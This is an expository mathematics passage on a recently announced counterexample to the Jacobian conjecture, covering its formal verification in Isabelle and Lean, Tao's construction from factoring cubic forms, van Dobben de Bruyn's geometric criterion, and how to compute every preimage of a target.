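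F maps the plane x = 0 one-to-one onto the plane c = 0. Every point of the surface γ = 0 also maps into the plane c = 0, so it has the same image as some point with x = 0. For example, the point (1, 0, 2) has γ = 2 − 0 − 2 = 0, and its image is (2, 6, 0). The point with x = 0 that has this image is (0, 6, 2 − 4·6²) = (0, 6, −142). So F(1, 0, 2) = F(0, 6, −142).

### Every counterexample must merge points

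Białynicki-Birula and Rosenlicht proved that every injective polynomial map from Cⁿ to Cⁿ, meaning one that never sends two different points to the same point, reaches every point and has a polynomial inverse. The theorem puts no condition on the determinant. No counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture can therefore be injective.

Both the complex numbers and the polynomials matter here. Over the real numbers, x ↦ x + x³ is injective and reaches every real number, but its inverse involves cube roots. Over the complex numbers, the map is not injective because it sends 0, i and −i to 0. With convergent power series instead of polynomials, an injective map from C² to itself can miss a whole open region, as an example of Pierre Fatou and Ludwig Bieberbach shows.

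For Keller maps, the theorem follows from two facts. First, as Gao notes, the number of preimages of a typical target equals the degree of the field extension that the map defines. This degree roughly measures how hard an equation one must solve to recover the inputs from the outputs. If the map is injective, the degree is 1, so each input is a quotient of polynomials in the outputs. Second, Keller proved in 1939 that an inverse of this form must be polynomial.

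*Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (Mboya, Mboya and Kinyanjui, 2026) gives an algebraic version of the result. A Keller map is an automorphism exactly when every polynomial in the input variables can be written as a polynomial in the output components. The polynomial x fails this test for F because it takes the values 0, 1 and −1 at Alpöge's three points, whereas any expression in f1, f2 and f3 has the same value at all three.

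### Why local inverses do not help

Near each of the three colliding points F is one-to-one and has a differentiable inverse, by the inverse function theorem. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for example, the Jacobian matrix has rows

(−9/16, −3/8, −1/8)

(3/8, 25/4, 3/4)

(−17/2, −3, −1),

and its determinant is 9/4 + 9/4 − 13/2 = −2.

So there are three local inverses around the target (−1/4, 0, 0), one for each preimage. If the target moves to (−1/4 + ε, 0, 0) for a small ε, the preimages move differently. The preimage (0, 0, −1/4) moves by (0, 0, ε). To first order in ε, the preimage at x = 1 moves by (2ε, 3ε, −26ε) and the one at x = −1 by (−2ε, −3ε, −26ε). Each local inverse is correct on its own small region, and the inverse function theorem guarantees nothing outside that region.

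The theorem does rule out preimages that merge, as the two preimages of (ε², y) under (x, y) ↦ (x², y) do when ε shrinks to zero. The points in each fibre over (a, 0, 0) stay well apart. The squared distance between the two points with x ≠ 0 is 4|x|² + 4|y|², which is at least 8|xy| = 12, so they are never closer than about 3.46. By a similar estimate, each of them is at least √3 away from (0, 0, a).

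The number of preimages drops from three to one at a = 0. Since preimages cannot merge, the other two must go to infinity as a approaches 0, as Gao explains for Keller maps in general.

Because of this escape to infinity, a local inverse that starts at an outer preimage cannot be extended to the whole line of targets (a, 0, 0). At a = −1/4, one outer preimage has x = 1. As a goes once around 0 in the complex plane, the relation x² = −1/(4a) makes x turn through half a circle to −1, so the two outer preimages change places. They are branches of one two-valued function with a branch point at a = 0, where x is infinite. Kraus's argument for two variables failed to exclude this kind of branching at infinity.

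A Keller map with no such escape is called proper. Gao shows that every proper Keller map is an automorphism, as do Mboya and colleagues. The constant determinant makes F invertible near each point but does not make it proper.

### The proofs that computers have checked

Ramos and colleagues wrote their Isabelle proof for the Archive of Formal Proofs, an online collection of proofs that Isabelle has checked. They built everything the proof needs from definitions instead of importing a determinant from a computer algebra program.

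The theory file, *Theory Jacobian_Counterexample*, first defines polynomials as expressions made from constants, variables, sums, products and whole-number powers. This makes f1, f2 and f3 polynomials by construction, with no separate proof needed. The file then gives the usual rules for differentiating each kind of expression, and a lemma proves for each of the five kinds that these rules give the true derivative at every complex point.

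The definitions that matter most are the following:

- A polynomial map P is polynomially invertible if some polynomial map Q satisfies Q(P(v)) = v and P(Q(v)) = v for every v.
- P is a Keller map if there is a nonzero d such that the Jacobian determinant equals d at every point.
- A counterexample is a Keller map that is not polynomially invertible, and a strong counterexample is a Keller map that is not injective.

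A short lemma shows that any map with a polynomial inverse is injective, so every strong counterexample is a counterexample. The proof does not use the harder converse, the theorem of Białynicki-Birula and Rosenlicht.

Alpöge's map appears only after this. Isabelle checks the determinant, verifies that the three points are distinct and have the image (−1/4, 0, 0), and derives that F is a strong counterexample. In the rescaled version with determinant 1, the common image is (1/8, 0, 0). The last and longest part adds variables to extend the counterexample to every dimension above three.

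The result also holds beyond the complex numbers. The determinant calculation works over any commutative ring, a number system with addition, subtraction and multiplication. The collision occurs over any field of characteristic zero, such as the rational, real or complex numbers. Such a field also allows division, and adding 1 to itself repeatedly never gives 0.

Two checks in Lean appeared on the day of the announcement, and Ramos and colleagues cite fixed versions of both. D. Cureton's repository formalizes the counterexample in Lean 4. A. Harrison's *Machine-Verified Anatomy of the Alpöge–Mathew–Fable Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* contains an independent verification with a Lean certificate.

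These machine-checked proofs add little to the arithmetic. Tao calls it "an extremely quick verification", and anyone who has followed the fractions above has already checked the collision. The proofs are more useful for tying that arithmetic to the exact statement of the conjecture. They rule out copying errors, faults in an algebra program and forgotten hypotheses, which matters for a problem with several incorrect published proofs. Ramos and colleagues disclose that they used AI assistance to construct their proof, but this does not affect its correctness, because Isabelle checked every step of the final version.

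Isabelle cannot check whether the definitions mean what mathematicians intend, so people still have to read them. For example, the Isabelle definition of a Keller map requires the Jacobian determinant to have the same value at every point, whereas algebraists usually require it to be a constant polynomial. These conditions can differ over a finite field, where a nonconstant polynomial can take the same value everywhere, but they are equivalent over a field of characteristic zero, which is always infinite.

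## Building the map by multiplying a linear and a quadratic polynomial

The calculations above prove that F is a counterexample, but they do not explain why such a formula should exist. On 21 July 2026, within two days of the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao posted an explanation that builds F by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. Tao splits the problem into three requirements: the map must be one-to-one near every point, it must send several points to the same point, and its domain must be a copy of C³. Multiplication meets the first two with little effort, so most of the work is in meeting the third.

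### The multiplication map

A form is a polynomial whose terms all have the same total degree. Take a linear form and a quadratic form in two variables X and Y:

L = ℓ0X + ℓ1Y

Q = q0X² + q1XY + q2Y².

Their product is a cubic form LQ = k0X³ + k1X²Y + k2XY² + k3Y³, with

k0 = ℓ0q0

k1 = ℓ0q1 + ℓ1q0

k2 = ℓ0q2 + ℓ1q1

k3 = ℓ1q2.

X and Y are only placeholders. The multiplication map is the polynomial map from C⁵ to C⁴ that takes the five coefficients of L and Q to the four coefficients of LQ.

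Over the complex numbers, every nonzero cubic form in two variables is a product L1L2L3 of three linear forms. In a typical cubic, no two of these are multiples of each other. Any one of them can then serve as L, with the product of the other two as Q. F is three-to-one because the pairs (L1, L2L3), (L2, L1L3) and (L3, L1L2) all have the same product.

The cubic X²Y − Y³/4 factors as Y(X − Y/2)(X + Y/2). Its three factorizations into a linear and a quadratic polynomial will turn out to be Alpöge's three points.

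The multiplication map also fails to be one-to-one because, for any nonzero λ, the pair (λL, λ⁻¹Q) has the same product as (L, Q). Taking λ close to 1 makes the two pairs arbitrarily close, so the map is not one-to-one even near a given pair. The construction has to remove this freedom to rescale while keeping the three factorizations.

### The resultant

The resultant of L and Q is the number

Res(L, Q) = ℓ0²q2 − ℓ0ℓ1q1 + ℓ1²q0.

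Tao defines it as the determinant of the matrix with rows (ℓ0, ℓ1, 0), (0, ℓ0, ℓ1) and (q0, q1, q2). It is also a value of Q. The form L is zero at (X, Y) = (ℓ1, −ℓ0), and substituting this point into Q gives exactly the expression above. So for a nonzero L, the resultant is zero when L divides Q, in other words when L and Q share a root, and otherwise it is not. (A root here means a ratio X : Y, so infinity can be a root too.)

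Multiplying L by λ and Q by μ multiplies the resultant by λ²μ. For the troublesome rescaling μ is λ⁻¹, and the factor is just λ. A pair with a nonzero resultant therefore has exactly one rescaling (λL, λ⁻¹Q) with resultant 1. Requiring

Res(L, Q) = 1

removes the freedom to rescale, while each of the three factorizations of a typical cubic survives with its own choice of λ. For X²Y − Y³/4 the three rescaled pairs are

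L = Y, Q = X² − Y²/4

L = X − Y/2, Q = XY + Y²/2

L = −X − Y/2, Q = −XY + Y²/2.

In the last pair the sign matters. The factors X + Y/2 and XY − Y²/2 have resultant −1, so λ = −1.

### One-to-one near every pair

The same condition makes multiplication one-to-one near each pair. If L and Q have resultant 1, the root of L differs from both roots of Q. A slight change in the coefficients of L and Q moves the three roots of LQ only slightly, so we can still tell which root of the new cubic came from L. That root determines the new L up to a factor, division gives the new Q up to the inverse factor, and the requirement that the resultant be 1 fixes the factor. Two nearby pairs with the same product must therefore be equal. The two roots of Q may coincide, because the argument doesn't require telling them apart.

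Tao makes this precise with a symmetry. A linear change of the variables X and Y with determinant 1 preserves the resultant, because it transforms L and Q together. Such a change can send the root of L to infinity. After a small change in the coefficients, that root is still very large and the roots of Q are still bounded, so the root of L cannot be confused with a root of Q.

There is also an algebraic version, which gives the derivative directly. Let L′ and Q′ be the rates at which L and Q change, and suppose that the product stays constant to first order. By the product rule,

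L′Q + LQ′ = 0.

So L divides L′Q. Since L and Q have no common root, L divides L′. This means L′ = μL for some number μ, and then Q′ = −μQ. Such a change alters the resultant at the rate μ·Res(L, Q) = μ. But the resultant has to stay at 1, so μ = 0, and L′ and Q′ are both zero. The derivative of the restricted multiplication map therefore sends no nonzero vector to zero.

### Choosing a three-dimensional slice

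The pairs with resultant 1 form a four-dimensional variety (the set of solutions of a polynomial equation) inside C⁵, and the cubics form a C⁴. Tao notes that the variety is not a copy of C⁴. If it were, the multiplication map would already be a counterexample in four dimensions. One way to see the difference is to fix L, which makes the resultant condition a single linear equation in q0, q1 and q2, whose solutions form a plane. L can be anything except zero, so the variety is a family of planes over C² with the origin removed. A three-dimensional sphere around the missing origin cannot shrink to a point, so the variety also contains a three-dimensional sphere that cannot shrink to a point, while every such sphere in C⁴ can.

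Tao avoids the obstacle by imposing one linear condition on the coefficients of the cubic. This reduces both the target space and the variety of pairs to three dimensions. The map remains one-to-one near every pair and three-to-one over a typical cubic, but the variety changes shape, and for a good choice of condition it becomes a copy of C³.

Only three kinds of condition need checking. Any linear condition on the coefficients of a cubic form fixes the value of some third-order differential operator, such as ∂X²∂Y, on that form. For example, applying ∂X²∂Y to LQ gives 2k1. These operators are cubic forms in ∂X and ∂Y, so they too split into three linear factors. A linear change of X and Y can turn any three different factors into any other three, up to scaling. Up to these changes, the kind of condition therefore depends only on whether the operator's factors are all different, two of them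 coincide, or all three do.

The slice fails when the operator's three linear factors are different. For example, the operator ∂X³ + ∂Y³ gives the slice k0 + k3 = 1. For a fixed L, this is a second linear equation for q0, q1 and q2, namely ℓ0q0 + ℓ1q2 = 1. Each equation defines a plane, and the two planes are never parallel, so they always meet in a line. The sliced variety is therefore a family of lines over C² minus the origin, and it still has the hole.

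A triple factor fails for a different reason. For example, if k0 = 1, then ℓ0q0 = 1, so ℓ0 is a nonconstant polynomial function on the variety that is never zero. No such function exists on C³, so the variety cannot be isomorphic to C³.

The slice that works comes from a repeated factor, with

k1 = ℓ0q1 + ℓ1q0 = 1.

For a fixed L with ℓ0 ≠ 0, the two planes again meet in a line. When ℓ0 = 0, they are the parallel planes q0 = 1/ℓ1² and q0 = 1/ℓ1, which are disjoint unless ℓ1 = 1, when they coincide. So L = Y is the only form with ℓ0 = 0 that has solutions, and its solutions form a plane that fills the hole.

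### Polynomial coordinates on the slice

Closing the hole does not yet prove that the variety is a copy of C³. For that one needs polynomial formulas in both directions. Call the variety V. It consists of the points (ℓ0, ℓ1, q0, q1, q2) in C⁵ that satisfy

ℓ0²q2 − ℓ0ℓ1q1 + ℓ1²q0 = 1

ℓ0q1 + ℓ1q0 = 1.

At first sight these are an unremarkable cubic equation and quadratic equation. If ℓ0 is not zero, however, the second equation gives q1 and the first then gives q2:

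q1 = (1 − ℓ1q0)/ℓ0

q2 = (1 + ℓ0ℓ1q1 − ℓ1²q0)/ℓ0² = (1 + ℓ1 − 2ℓ1²q0)/ℓ0².

This part of V is a copy of C³ with the plane ℓ0 = 0 removed, and ℓ0, ℓ1 and q0 are its coordinates.

If ℓ0 = 0, the equations become ℓ1²q0 = 1 and ℓ1q0 = 1. Dividing the first by the second gives ℓ1 = 1, so q0 = 1. Tao calls this a "key miracle," because a cubic and a quadratic equation in two unknowns can have as many as six solutions, but these have only one. The other two coefficients, q1 and q2, are free, so this part of V is a plane.

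The two parts still have to fit together. The coordinates ℓ0, ℓ1 and q0 can't distinguish points on the plane, since they equal 0, 1 and 1 everywhere on it. Coordinates that can do so have to measure how ℓ1 and q0 approach 1 as ℓ0 approaches 0.

Write x for ℓ0. Multiplying the second equation of V by ℓ1 and subtracting the first gives

ℓ1 − 1 = 2ℓ0ℓ1q1 − ℓ0²q2.

The right side is a multiple of ℓ0. Hence

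ℓ1 = 1 + xy, where y = 2ℓ1q1 − ℓ0q2.

For q0 it is necessary to go one order further, because the formula for q2 divides by ℓ0². That formula rearranges to 2ℓ1²q0 = 1 + ℓ1 − x²q2. If one ignores multiples of x², this says

2(1 + 2xy)q0 = 2 + xy,

and multiplying by (1 − 2xy)/2 gives q0 = 1 − (3/2)xy, again up to a multiple of x². So

q0 = 1 − (3/2)xy + x²w

for some third coordinate w. Like y, it is a polynomial in the coefficients of L and Q, and Tao's formula for it is

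w = 2q1² + q0q2 + 6ℓ1q1² + 3ℓ1q0q2 − (9/2)q2.

Now substitute ℓ1 and q0 into the fractions for q1 and q2. All the denominators cancel:

q1 = y/2 − xw + (3/2)xy² − x²yw

q2 = −2w + 4y² − 4xyw + 3xy³ − 2x²y²w.

These formulas also work on the plane where x = 0. There they give q1 = y/2 and q2 = 4y² − 2w, so every point of the plane comes from exactly one choice of y and w. Thus x, y and w are polynomials in the five coefficients, the five coefficients are polynomials in x, y and w, and the two sets of formulas are inverses, so V is a copy of C³.

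### From the slice to F

In the new coordinates, the map sends (x, y, w) to the three coefficients k0, k2 and k3 of LQ. The fourth, k1, is always 1. Tao calculates that the Jacobian determinant is −1. To get Alpöge's version, put w = −z/2 and set

f1 = k3, f2 = 2k2, f3 = 2k0.

These changes also explain why the determinant is −2. Swapping the first and third outputs changes the sign of the determinant, doubling two outputs multiplies it by 4, and replacing w by −z/2 multiplies it by −1/2. The result is (−1)·(−1)·4·(−1/2) = −2.

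With w = −z/2, the coefficients of L and Q are expressions that were already visible in F:

ℓ0 = x

ℓ1 = 1 + xy = u

q0 = γ/2

q1 = (y + xz + 3xy² + x²yz)/2

q2 = u²z + y²(4 + 3xy).

The first component is f1 = ℓ1q2 = u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy). For the second, the definition of y gives 2ℓ1q1 = y + xq2, so f2 = 2xq2 + 2ℓ1q1 = y + 3xq2. The third is f3 = 2ℓ0q0 = xγ. The expression u²z + y²(4 + 3xy) appears in both f1 and f2 because it is q2, the last coefficient of Q. The components f1 and f3 factor because the first and last coefficients of a product LQ are each the product of one coefficient from L and one from Q.

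A target (a, b, c) now stands for the cubic form

(c/2)X³ + X²Y + (b/2)XY² + aY³,

and a point (x, y, z) that F sends there stands for a way of splitting off the linear factor xX + (1 + xy)Y, so finding preimages comes down to factoring a cubic. For Alpöge's target (−1/4, 0, 0) the cubic is X²Y − Y³/4. Its three rescaled linear factors were Y, X − Y/2 and −X − Y/2. Reading off x and 1 + xy gives x = 0 for the first, x = 1 and y = −3/2 for the second, and x = −1 and y = 3/2 for the third. In the second and third, the last coefficient of Q is 1/2, so

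z/4 + (9/4)(−1/2) = 1/2,

and z = 13/2. For L = Y, the coefficients q1 = 0 and q2 = −1/4 give y = 0 and z = −1/4.

The construction also shows that the Jacobian determinant of F is constant, without using the table of cancelling coefficients. The derivative of multiplication sends no nonzero direction to zero, and the coordinates on V have polynomial inverses, so the determinant is a polynomial that is never zero and is therefore constant.

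The scaling symmetry of F also comes from the forms. Replacing L(X, Y) by L(λX, Y) and Q(X, Y) by λ⁻²Q(λX, Y) leaves the resultant and k1 unchanged, so this substitution maps V to itself. In the coordinates of V, it sends (x, y, z) to (λx, y/λ, z/λ²) and multiplies k3, k2 and k0 by λ⁻², λ⁻¹ and λ, respectively.

Harish reuses the trick of fixing one coefficient at 1 in a construction whose targets are polynomials of degree at most n with linear coefficient 1. *Coordinate descents, monodromy, and finite normalization of marked-root maps* (Fonollosa, 2026) studies this construction. For n = 3, the construction gives (f1, −f2/2, f3/2), Alpöge's map with its outputs rescaled.

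### Jiang's cover of projective space

Tao's calculation shows that the slice with a repeated factor is a copy of C³, but he writes that he does not have "a completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. In particular, he does not explain why a repeated factor should give the equations ℓ1²q0 = 1 and ℓ1q0 = 1 a single common solution.

A geometric description of the map had appeared on X the day before Tao's post. Van Dobben de Bruyn (2026), in *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line*, attributes it to Andy Jiang, who also found it with AI. It uses projective space Pⁿ, whose points are lists of n + 1 numbers, not all zero, with two lists counting as the same point if one is a multiple of the other. Linear forms up to scaling make up P¹, quadratic forms make up P² and cubic forms make up P³. Multiplication therefore gives a map

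φ: P¹ × P² → P³.

In terms of roots, φ combines a point of P¹ and an unordered pair of points of P¹ into an unordered triple. It is a ramified cover, which means that a typical triple has three preimages, but some of these merge when points of the triple coincide. They merge on the surface R, given by Res(L, Q) = 0, where the single point equals one of the pair.

To get an ordinary polynomial map, Jiang removes a plane H from P³, which leaves a copy of C³. From P¹ × P², he removes R and every point that φ sends into H. The restricted map is one-to-one near every point because R is gone, but it is still typically three-to-one overall.

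This is Tao's construction without the normalizations. Let H be the plane k1 = 0. Res(L, Q) and k1 are both nonzero on the part of P¹ × P² that Jiang keeps. Multiplying L by λ and Q by μ turns these two numbers into λ²μ·Res(L, Q) and λμ·k1, and exactly one choice of λ and μ makes both equal to 1. So each point of this part corresponds to exactly one point of V.

The description also shows how preimages escape to infinity. For the targets (a, 0, 0), the cubic is Y(X² + aY²). As a tends to 0, both linear factors of X² + aY² approach X. If L is one of them, its root approaches a root of Q, and the resultant of the unscaled pair tends to 0. Keeping the resultant at 1 requires multiplying L by larger and larger numbers, so x, the first coefficient of L, goes to infinity. Mboya and colleagues describe the space obtained by adding back the pairs with a shared root. It is smooth, its map to the target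 C³ is proper, and the added surface is a copy of C².

### Van Dobben de Bruyn's criterion

Van Dobben de Bruyn gives a necessary and sufficient condition on H for the complement of two surfaces in P¹ × P² to be a copy of C³. The condition does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

The condition depends on how the plane H meets the curve of perfect cubes (αX + βY)³ in P³. These are the forms whose three roots coincide, and van Dobben de Bruyn calls the curve the small diagonal. A plane in P³ meets the curve in three points, counted with multiplicity. It is tangent at a point that counts at least twice, and osculating at a point that counts three times. He proves that the complement is a copy of C³ exactly when H is tangent but not osculating.

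Tao's three types of slice are the three ways a plane can meet this curve. For (αX + βY)³, the coefficient k1 is 3α²β. It has a double zero at α = 0 and a simple zero at β = 0, so the plane k1 = 0 is tangent to the curve at Y³ and crosses it at X³. The coefficient k0 is α³, which has a triple zero at α = 0, so the plane k0 = 0 osculates the curve at Y³. The plane k0 + k3 = 0 meets the curve where α³ + β³ = 0, at three separate points.

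| Condition on the cubic | Factors of Tao's operator | How the plane H meets the curve of cubes | Solutions over a field with N elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| k0 + k3 = 1 | all different | crosses at three points | N³ − N |
| k1 = 1 | two equal | tangent at one point, crosses at another | N³ |
| k0 = 1 | all equal | osculating at one point | N³ − N² |

The last column gives the number of solutions to the same equations when the coefficients come from a finite number system with N elements. A copy of three-dimensional space has N³ points, so this count alone excludes the first and third types. Van Dobben de Bruyn rules out the first type with an abstract form of the same count.

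His theorem follows from a more general result about families of projective spaces over P¹. Here the family is P¹ × P², in which each linear form L has its own projective plane of quadratic forms Q. In a typical plane, the surface R and the preimage of H each cut out a line. The general result is that the complement of two such surfaces is a copy of C³ exactly when their degrees in L differ by one and the two lines coincide for exactly one L. The resultant has degree 2 in L and k1 has degree 1, so the first condition holds. The second depends on H. Van Dobben de Bruyn shows that the lines coincide at a given L exactly when H is tangent, but not osculating, to the curve at L³.

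For the plane k1 = 0, this happens only at L = Y. The equations of the two lines are then ℓ1²q0 = 0 and ℓ1q0 = 0, which both reduce to q0 = 0. So the single solution that Tao found in coordinates comes from the point where H is tangent to the curve of cubes. A plane can be tangent to the curve at only one point, because two tangencies would give at least four intersections, counted with multiplicity, and there are only three.

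H cannot be an osculating plane, because its preimage would then contain the whole plane of quadratic forms at the point of contact and so break into two surfaces. With R, that would mean removing three surfaces from P¹ × P², but the complement can be a copy of C³ only if exactly two are removed. In coordinates, this case is the slice k0 = 1, where ℓ0 is never zero.

To prove that the two conditions are enough, van Dobben de Bruyn first projects the three-dimensional problem to a surface. He then modifies the removed curves on that surface, replacing points by curves and shrinking other curves to points, which leaves the complement unchanged. These changes make it clear that the complement is a family of lines over a line, and hence a copy of C². Returning to three dimensions adds a free coordinate and gives C³. He remarks that many explanations posted online find a single plane that works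 but do not show that the others fail. David Speyer gives a different geometric account, which Gao develops, in terms of the tangent lines of a plane curve.

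## Solving for every preimage of a point

Tao's construction turns the search for preimages into the factoring of a cubic, and finding a linear factor of a cubic amounts to finding a root. One equation in one unknown therefore yields every preimage of a target (a, b, c). The equation is K(r) = 0, where

K(r) = cr³ − 2r² + br − 2a.

The associated cubic K(r) is the target's cubic form written in one variable. Setting X = −r and Y = 1 in (c/2)X³ + X²Y + (b/2)XY² + aY³ and multiplying by −2 gives K(r). Under the same substitution, the linear factor xX + (1 + xy)Y is zero when r = (1 + xy)/x.

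### Each preimage gives a simple root

The correspondence also follows directly from the formula for F, without any forms. Take a point (x, y, z) with x ≠ 0, let (a, b, c) be its image, and put r = u/x, which is the same as y + 1/x. In terms of u and γ, the components of F satisfy

x²a = u + u² − γu³, xb = 2 + 4u − 3γu² and c = xγ.

Multiplying K(r) by x² and substituting gives

x²K(r) = γu³ − 2u² + (2u + 4u² − 3γu³) − 2(u + u² − γu³) = 0,

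so r is a root of K. The derivative is K′(r) = 3cr² − 4r + b, and the same substitution gives

xK′(r) = 3γu² − 4u + (2 + 4u − 3γu²) = 2.

Hence K′(r) = 2/x. This is never zero, so r is a simple root of K, meaning it occurs only once.

Mboya and colleagues also use the root r. Shaska and Gao use the product cr instead, which makes the leading coefficient 1. Their equation gives no information when c = 0, so they solve that case separately.

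### Each simple root gives a preimage

Going backwards, a simple root r of K determines the point:

x = 2/K′(r)

y = r − K′(r)/2

z = (2x − 3x²y − c)/x³.

The first formula is K′(r) = 2/x rearranged, the second is y = r − 1/x, and the third comes from solving f3 = c for z. So each root comes from at most one point with x ≠ 0.

We still need to check that the map sends this point to (a, b, c). Let its image be (a′, b′, c′). The choice of z makes c′ = c. By the calculation above, the associated cubic of the image has r as a root, with derivative 2/x there. The same is true of K. The two derivatives at r are 3cr² − 4r + b′ and 3cr² − 4r + b, so b′ = b. Both cubics are zero at r, so a′ = a as well.

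Points with x = 0 need separate treatment, because r = (1 + xy)/x is then infinite. Their images have c = 0, and for such targets K has degree 2 at most. The missing third root is at infinity. To see it, put r = 1/q and multiply K by q³, which gives

c − 2q + bq² − 2aq³.

Infinity corresponds to q = 0, which is a root exactly when c = 0. It is then a simple root, because the coefficient of q is −2. The matching preimage is (0, b, a − 4b²), the only point with x = 0 that F sends to (a, b, 0).

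The preimages of every target correspond one-to-one to the simple roots of its cubic, counting infinity as a possible root. For example, the target (2, 6, 0) has K(r) = −2(r − 1)(r − 2), so the roots are 1, 2 and infinity. The root 1 gives (1, 0, 2) and infinity gives (0, 6, −142), which are the two points in the earlier example of a collision. The root 2 gives a third preimage, (−1, 3, 11).

### Three targets

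For the target (0, −3, 1) the associated cubic is

K(r) = r³ − 2r² − 3r = r(r + 1)(r − 3),

with derivative K′(r) = 3r² − 4r − 3. All three roots are simple.

| Root r | K′(r) | Preimage (x, y, z) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | (−2/3, 3/2, 117/8) |
| −1 | 4 | (1/2, −3, 18) |
| 3 | 12 | (1/6, −3, −90) |

Substitution confirms the second row. At (1/2, −3, 18) we have xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. Then f1 = −18/8 + 9/4 = 0, f2 = −3 + (3/2)(18/4 − 9/2) = −3, and f3 = 1 + 9/4 − 9/4 = 1.

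Anyone can make up more targets of this kind by starting from the roots. Choose three different numbers r1, r2 and r3 whose sum is not zero, and set

c = 2/(r1 + r2 + r3), b = c(r1r2 + r1r3 + r2r3) and a = c·r1r2r3/2.

The associated cubic of (a, b, c) then has exactly these roots. Rational roots give rational preimages, so F has infinitely many triple collisions between rational points.

The target (0, 1, 1) has the cubic K(r) = r³ − 2r² + r = r(r − 1)². At the root r = 0, the derivative is 1, which gives the preimage (2, −1/2, 9/8). At the double root r = 1, the derivative is 0, so x = 2/K′(r) is undefined and there is no second preimage.

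Moving the target slightly brings the missing preimages back. For (0, 1 − ε², 1) the cubic is r(r − 1 − ε)(r − 1 + ε), and the two roots near 1 give

x = 1/(ε(1 + ε)) and x = −1/(ε(1 − ε)),

both with y = 1 − ε². At ε = 1/10 the two values of x are about 9.1 and −11.1, and at ε = 1/100 they are about 99 and −101. As the roots approach each other, the points move apart in opposite directions, with y tending to 1 and z to 0.

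The same thing happens at every double root. If c ≠ 0, then K(r) = c(r − r1)(r − r2)(r − r3), and therefore

K′(r1) = c(r1 − r2)(r1 − r3).

When r1 and r2 come together, K′ tends to zero at both of them, and x = 2/K′ goes to infinity.

The target (4/27, 4/3, 1) has the associated cubic

K(r) = r³ − 2r² + (4/3)r − 8/27 = (r − 2/3)³.

Its only root is a triple root, so it has no simple root and no point of C³ maps to this target. So F, which is not injective, is not surjective either.

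### Three preimages, one or none

The coefficient of r² in the associated cubic is always −2, so the cubic is never identically zero and has three roots, counted with multiplicity and including any at infinity. These can be three simple roots, a double root and a simple root, or a triple root. Only simple roots give preimages, so a target has three preimages, one, or none.

The discriminant, a polynomial in the coefficients of a cubic, is zero exactly when the cubic has a repeated root. For K it equals 4Δ, where

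Δ = b² − b³c − 16a + 18abc − 27a²c².

The equation Δ = 0 describes a surface in the space of targets. On it lies the curve of targets whose cubic has a triple root. To find the curve, compare K(r) with c(r − ρ)³. The coefficients give 3cρ = 2, b = 3cρ² = 2ρ and 2a = cρ³, and eliminating ρ leaves

a = b²/12 and bc = 4/3.

These are the points (4/(27c²), 4/(3c), c) with c ≠ 0. Shaska notes that they form a single orbit of the scaling symmetry, so applying the symmetry to (4/27, 4/3, 1) for every nonzero λ gives the whole curve.

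| Target | Roots of K | Preimages | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ ≠ 0 | three simple | 3 | (0, −3, 1), where Δ = 36 |
| Δ = 0, off the curve | one double, one simple | 1 | (0, 1, 1) |
| On the curve a = b²/12, bc = 4/3 | one triple | 0 | (4/27, 4/3, 1) |

Gao's classification agrees with this in every case. His polynomial for the surface is 27a²c² − 18abc + 16a + b³c − b², which is −Δ, and his formula for the missed curve is the one above with c as the parameter. He also solves the case c = 0 directly from the components of F and finds one preimage if b² = 16a and three otherwise, which is consistent with Δ = b² − 16a when c = 0.

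A typical target has Δ ≠ 0 and so has three preimages. The geometric degree of a map is the number of preimages of a typical target, so F has geometric degree 3, although its components have degrees 7, 6 and 4.

One can also eliminate r and get an equation for x alone. Enrich Lucas and Planas-Vilanova (2026), in *Around the base ideal and the base locus of a Keller map*, do this by hand, starting from the components of F. With the signs changed, their result is

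Δx³ − (4 − 3bc)x + 2c = 0.

The equation has no x² term, so when Δ ≠ 0 the x-coordinates of the three preimages add up to zero. For (0, −3, 1) they are −2/3, 1/2 and 1/6. The missing term gives another explanation for why preimages disappear two at a time. When Δ becomes zero, the equation drops from degree 3 to degree 1, leaving only x = 2c/(4 − 3bc). This solution also goes to infinity if the target moves along the surface Δ = 0 towards the missed curve, where 4 − 3bc = 0.

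At (4/27, 4/3, 1) both Δ and 4 − 3bc are zero, and the equation for x becomes 2 = 0. Enrich Lucas and Planas-Vilanova use this to prove that the target has no preimage over any field of characteristic zero. They also give a short program that finds polynomials P1, P2 and P3 with

P1·(f1 − 4/27) + P2·(f2 − 4/3) + P3·(f3 − 1) = 1.

If (4/27, 4/3, 1) had a preimage, all three brackets would be zero there, and so would the left side. Subtracting this target from F therefore gives a Keller map whose three components are never all zero at the same point. Cleto Miranda-Neto considered this possibility in a 2019 paper on Keller maps but did not believe it could occur.

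The roots of K always distinguish the preimages, but the equation for x may not, because two preimages can share the same x. Gao shows that, for c ≠ 0, this happens exactly when the remaining root of K is 2/(3c). The three roots add up to 2/c, so this value is their average, and the condition means that the roots are evenly spaced. For example, the target (1, 11/3, 1/3) gives the roots 1, 2 and 3, and its preimages include (3, 2/3, −37/81) and (3, 8/3, −199/81).

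### Why a proper Keller map is one-to-one

A map is proper if the inputs it sends into any bounded region form a bounded set. For example, x ↦ x² on the complex numbers is proper.

Gao uses coverings to prove that a proper Keller map is an automorphism, as do Mboya and colleagues. A map is a covering if every target point has a small region around it whose preimage splits into separate pieces, called sheets, and the map sends each sheet one-to-one onto the region, with a continuous inverse. Squaring, as a map from the nonzero complex numbers to themselves, is a covering with two sheets, one for each square root.

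Let P be a proper Keller map of Cⁿ, and let p be any point in Cⁿ. The preimages of p form a bounded set because P is proper. There are only finitely many, since otherwise they would accumulate at some point, which would also be a preimage of p by continuity, and P would not be one-to-one near it. The preimages have small, non-overlapping regions around them, each of which P maps one-to-one onto a region around p.

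Targets close enough to p have no preimages outside the small regions. Otherwise, there would be a sequence of points outside the regions whose images converge to p. Because P is proper, the sequence would be bounded, so a subsequence would converge to a point outside the regions. That point would be another preimage of p, which is impossible because the regions contain all of p's preimages, so P is a covering.

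The rest of the proof uses the fact that Cⁿ is simply connected, which means that it is connected and every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the space. A loop in Cⁿ can shrink this way because each of its points can move in a straight line to one fixed point of the loop.

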